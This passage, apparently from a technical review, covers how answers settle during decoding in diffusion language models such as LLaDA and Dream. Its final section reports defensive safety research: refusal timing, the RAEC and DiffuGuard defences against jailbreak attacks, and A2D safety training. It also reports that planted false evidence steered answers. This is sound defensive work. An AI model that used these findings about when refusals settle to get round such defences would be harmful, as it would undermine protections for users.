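Lu also describes a coarse-to-fine pattern, in which a word's part of speech can be recovered earlier than the word itself. A simple probe identified the part of speech 58% of the time at the start and 60% at the end, and the exact word 13% and 16% of the time. Accuracy barely changed in either case, so the results mostly show that the exact word is harder to identify, not that it settles later.

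A diffusion language model's final answer can be readable before decoding ends. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) reports that up to 99% of test cases can be decoded correctly with half the steps. Its method, Prophet, stops once the gap in confidence between candidate tokens is large enough, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4.

Revealing the answer early can also do harm, as in the pen example. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary decoding with a version that reveals tokens only near the leftmost hidden position. On 1,069 school maths questions, ordinary decoding more often fixed the answer before the reasoning that precedes it in the text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened the accuracy gap between the two methods. When the response was short, LLaDA filled most of it with reasoning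 generated after the answer, too late to help.

### A hidden answer can already be committed

*The Answer Is Not the State* (Liao and Li, 2026) tested whether new evidence can still change an answer partway through a run. Once the model had revealed its answer, evidence did not change it in any of 395 cases, because the decoding rule keeps revealed answers fixed. On arithmetic problems, Dream's answer was still hidden in 78% of runs at step 2 of 32, and correct evidence added at that step raised accuracy by 36 points. By step 20, the answer was still hidden in only 16% of runs, and correct evidence did not raise accuracy. LLaDA had revealed most of its answers by step 2.

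Answers probably settle later in ordinary text than in the arithmetic test, which reserves a single position for the answer. Yeom and colleagues found that answers appear much earlier in a reserved position than in free-form writing.

The more important experiment used 150 multiple-choice questions and three models. Liao and Li added evidence at step 20 and hid part of the response again at step 24. With correct evidence, accuracy was 41% if they hid nothing, 56% if they hid only the answer, and 97% if they hid the reasoning as well. The old reasoning had kept leading the model back to the old answer. When they replaced it with reasoning from a run with opposite evidence, the new answer moved towards that run's answer by 28 points more than when they shuffled the same tokens.

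As with images, going back this far also discards what was good. When evidence had arrived early on the arithmetic problems, hiding everything again cut Dream's accuracy from 64% to 38%. Hiding everything also makes the model follow whatever evidence is present. With deliberately false evidence in the multiple-choice test, the model gave the planted wrong answer 90% of the time. Old reasoning also affects some models more than others. In free-form answers, hiding it helped LLaDA by 46 points and a related model, iLLaDA, by 63, but Dream by only 1.

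### Critical windows in text

*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* shows that data made of separate symbols can pass through the same stages as images, with a split between classes followed by a collapse onto single training examples. The analysis covers strings of +1s and −1s from two classes, and the noise flips values at random instead of hiding them. If each step multiplies the remaining signal by 1 − β, the classes separate at

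τ_S = ln Λ / (2β)

Here Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix with its diagonal set to zero, so it measures how strongly the values vary together. The formula comes from the condition that Biroli and colleagues found for images, in which the square of the remaining signal, multiplied by Λ, equals 1.

Suppose each string has 1,000 values, and 75% of them are +1 in one class and 25% in the other. Λ is then about 250, and the classes separate when noise has flipped 47% of the values (50% would be pure noise). The split is equally early if values are hidden instead of flipped. With 98% of the values still hidden (t = 0.98), a majority vote among the 20 visible ones identifies the class about 99% of the time. Broad choices that affect many words could therefore settle almost immediately. The paper's experiments on real data used binarised handwritten digits and film tags, so the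 evidence for language is indirect.

*Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares hiding with other kinds of noise. In its model problem, the data are a large set of random bit strings, and generation must end on one of them. Suppose there are 2^300 strings, each 1,000 bits long. Each revealed bit rules out about half of the remaining strings, so about 1,000 still fit after 290 bits. After 310 bits, the chance that a wrong string still fits is about 1 in 1,000. The choice of string therefore settles within about 2% of the noise range, around t = 0.70.

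Random flips blur this transition because the number of flipped bits varies from run to run. The window covers a share of the noise range proportional to √((ln d)/d) for flips and Gaussian noise, but only (ln d)/d for hiding. For d = 1,000, these shares are 8% and 0.7%, ignoring constant factors. A sampler with a slightly inaccurate network must find the window before it can generate a correct string. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes about √d network runs with flips or Gaussian noise and about d with hiding.

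For flips, the paper gives a statistic that locates the window:

T = x·m(x) − d·s

Here x is a random string of +1s and −1s, m(x) is the network's estimate of the clean string behind it, and s is the share of signal left. The product x·m(x) measures how well the two strings agree, and d·s is the agreement expected if every string were possible. In the example, the window lies where 19% of the bits have flipped. When 30% have flipped, T is close to 0. When 10% have flipped, d·s is 800, but the agreement between a random string and its nearest allowed string is only about 620, so T is −180 or lower. The algorithm starts at high noise, calculates the median of T over many random strings, and lowers the noise until the median is clearly negative.

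This low-compute search doesn't work for LLaDA or Dream, which hide tokens. Real text also involves many overlapping choices, each perhaps with its own window, while the random strings involve only one choice.

### Finding the steps that matter in training

Preference training for text has the same problem as for images, since one final score has to guide many steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaDA and Dream reveal over 80% of tokens with at least 0.9 confidence. The less certain tokens are often connecting words in maths and instruction words in code. The paper's method, RLDF, therefore trains on 16 of roughly 256 steps and samples uncertain steps more often. A step's weight is exp(u/c), where u is the average of −ln p over the tokens it reveals and c is an adjustable temperature. With c = 0.5, a step that reveals a token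 at p = 0.3 has ten times the weight of one at p = 0.95.

From each selected state, RLDF trains the model on the finished response but leaves out tokens with a predicted probability below 0.2. With 256-token responses, accuracy on the maths test MATH500 rose from 36.4% to 43.8% for LLaDA and from 38.0% to 48.6% for Dream. Training was less stable when the method sampled steps more evenly, which supports focusing on uncertain steps.

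In *DACA-GRPO*, Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026) measure how much each step raises the average log-probability of the tokens that the model eventually writes in the positions still hidden after that step. They then compare this rise across six responses to the same prompt. If it is z standard deviations above the average, the tokens from that step get 1 + 0.1·z times the usual credit. In a response that scored badly, the same factor increases the penalty.

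These weights stay between 0.79 and 1.21 and take almost no extra computation. Adding them to three existing training methods raised maths accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points on average. The effect on Sudoku varied by method. The share of correctly filled cells rose much more with one method, from 35% to 71%, than with another, where it rose from 25.9% to 26.8% at the shortest response length. The full method combines the weights with a better estimate of how probable a response is, made by predicting each token with three quarters of the others visible. It improved scores by up to 4.8 points in maths, 7.4 in code and 14.1 in producing correctly structured data.

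In *DTCA*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) group tokens by word class. Before training, they reveal tokens one at a time and measure how much each token raises the model's confidence at the remaining positions. Verbs raise it most, followed by nouns and names, while words such as "the" raise it little. Each class gets a weight w between 0.8 and 1.2. A step's importance is the sum of w·(1 − p) over its tokens, and training uses the most important steps until they account for 70% of the total importance. The same weights divide each step's credit among its tokens.

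The table gives LLaDA's accuracy in percent for three response lengths. The RLDF team's own results are for one token per step.

| Model | MATH500, 128 | 256 | 512 | GSM8K, 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, DTCA team's test | 30.8 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| RLDF, DTCA team's test | 36.2 | 41.2 | 42.6 | 77.2 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| RLDF, own team's test | 40.8 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 79.3 | 84.6 | 84.5 |
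| DTCA | 39.8 | 43.2 | 44.0 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 85.4 |

DTCA clearly beats RLDF in the DTCA team's own test, but its lead over the scores that the RLDF team published is much smaller. Scores on MATH500's 500 questions have a standard error of about 2 points, so the two methods are about equal there.

DACA-GRPO and DTCA both measure how much a token narrows down the rest of the text, not whether it improves the text. A wrong number early in a sum, for example, can make everything after it more predictable. During training, only the final score shows whether that narrowing was good or bad.

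### When a refusal settles

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tracked refusals of harmful requests in LLaDA and Dream. Refusal words such as "sorry" were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of steps. The researchers also tested intervening at a chosen step, where they revealed a refusal word if it was the top prediction and otherwise left the run unchanged. The benefit faded when they intervened after about step 8, but this may be because the later interventions changed fewer runs.

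*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by inserting the word in every run, at steps ranging from 1 to 32 of 64. Earlier insertion still worked better, and inserting the word early reduced harmful answers by about 23 points more than inserting it in the middle of the run. This is good evidence that a harmful answer becomes harder to change as generation proceeds, but it doesn't show when the answer is settled. Finding that point would require a resampling test.

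Diffusion language models often come close to refusing before they give a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues found that a refusal word was the top prediction at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, but the model revealed one in only 4%. The signal lasted about 7 steps in unsafe responses and 21 in safe ones. Their decoding method, RAEC, reveals a refusal word if the signal stays strong for three steps in a row near the start. On the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, this lowered the share of unsafe answers from 29% to 23% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5% for Dream. Scores on maths and news classification hardly changed, but these tasks rarely look like harmful requests, so they are a weak test for unnecessary refusals.

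DiffuGuard, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, also treats early steps differently. It adds randomness to the choice of which tokens to keep, because favouring the most confident ones can prevent a refusal. It steadily reduces this randomness over the run to protect the quality of the text. It then checks finished blocks of text, and hides and rewrites suspicious parts. Across six kinds of attack, the attacks' average success rate fell from 48% to 15%.

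Safety training can cover the later steps too. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared safety-trained versions of LLaDA with the original on harmful text. The models' predictions differed strongly in the earliest steps, but the difference soon shrank, whatever order the tokens were revealed in. A2D therefore hides a random share of the tokens in harmful responses, from almost none to all, and trains the model to predict an end-of-text marker at every hidden position, so that it learns to stop however much of the response is already revealed. On average over five kinds of test, A2D cut LLaDA's harmful answers from 60% to 7%, while ordinary refusal training cut them only to 52%. General ability changed little with A2D.

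Monitoring the probability of the end-of-text marker during generation can also detect harmful requests. Checking it at the first step stopped these requests up to 19 times faster, with no false alarms on a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The whole response is still hidden at that step, so the check relies only on the prompt, much like the earliest detectors for images.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

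The distinction between readable, committed and changeable carries over to text, as does the advantage of acting early, but the timing rules based on frequency and image size do not. Every response starts with all its tokens hidden instead of from random noise, so all variety comes from random choices during sampling. If the sampler always writes the most likely token, the prompt and the rule for revealing tokens alone determine the text.

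A late correction can still slightly alter an image latent, because its values keep changing until the last step. In a language model, a revealed token stays fixed unless the sampler hides it again, and the multiple-choice experiment suggests that the sampler often has to hide the surrounding reasoning as well.

The noise-and-regenerate test is also less reliable for text than for images. Text models train on randomly hidden tokens, but when generating they first reveal the tokens they predict most confidently. He and colleagues identify this mismatch as a problem for training. It also means that hiding random words in a finished answer creates states that ordinary generation may rarely reach. To find when an answer is settled, it is safer to run the resampling test on half-revealed responses from real runs, sampling tokens from their predicted probabilities.
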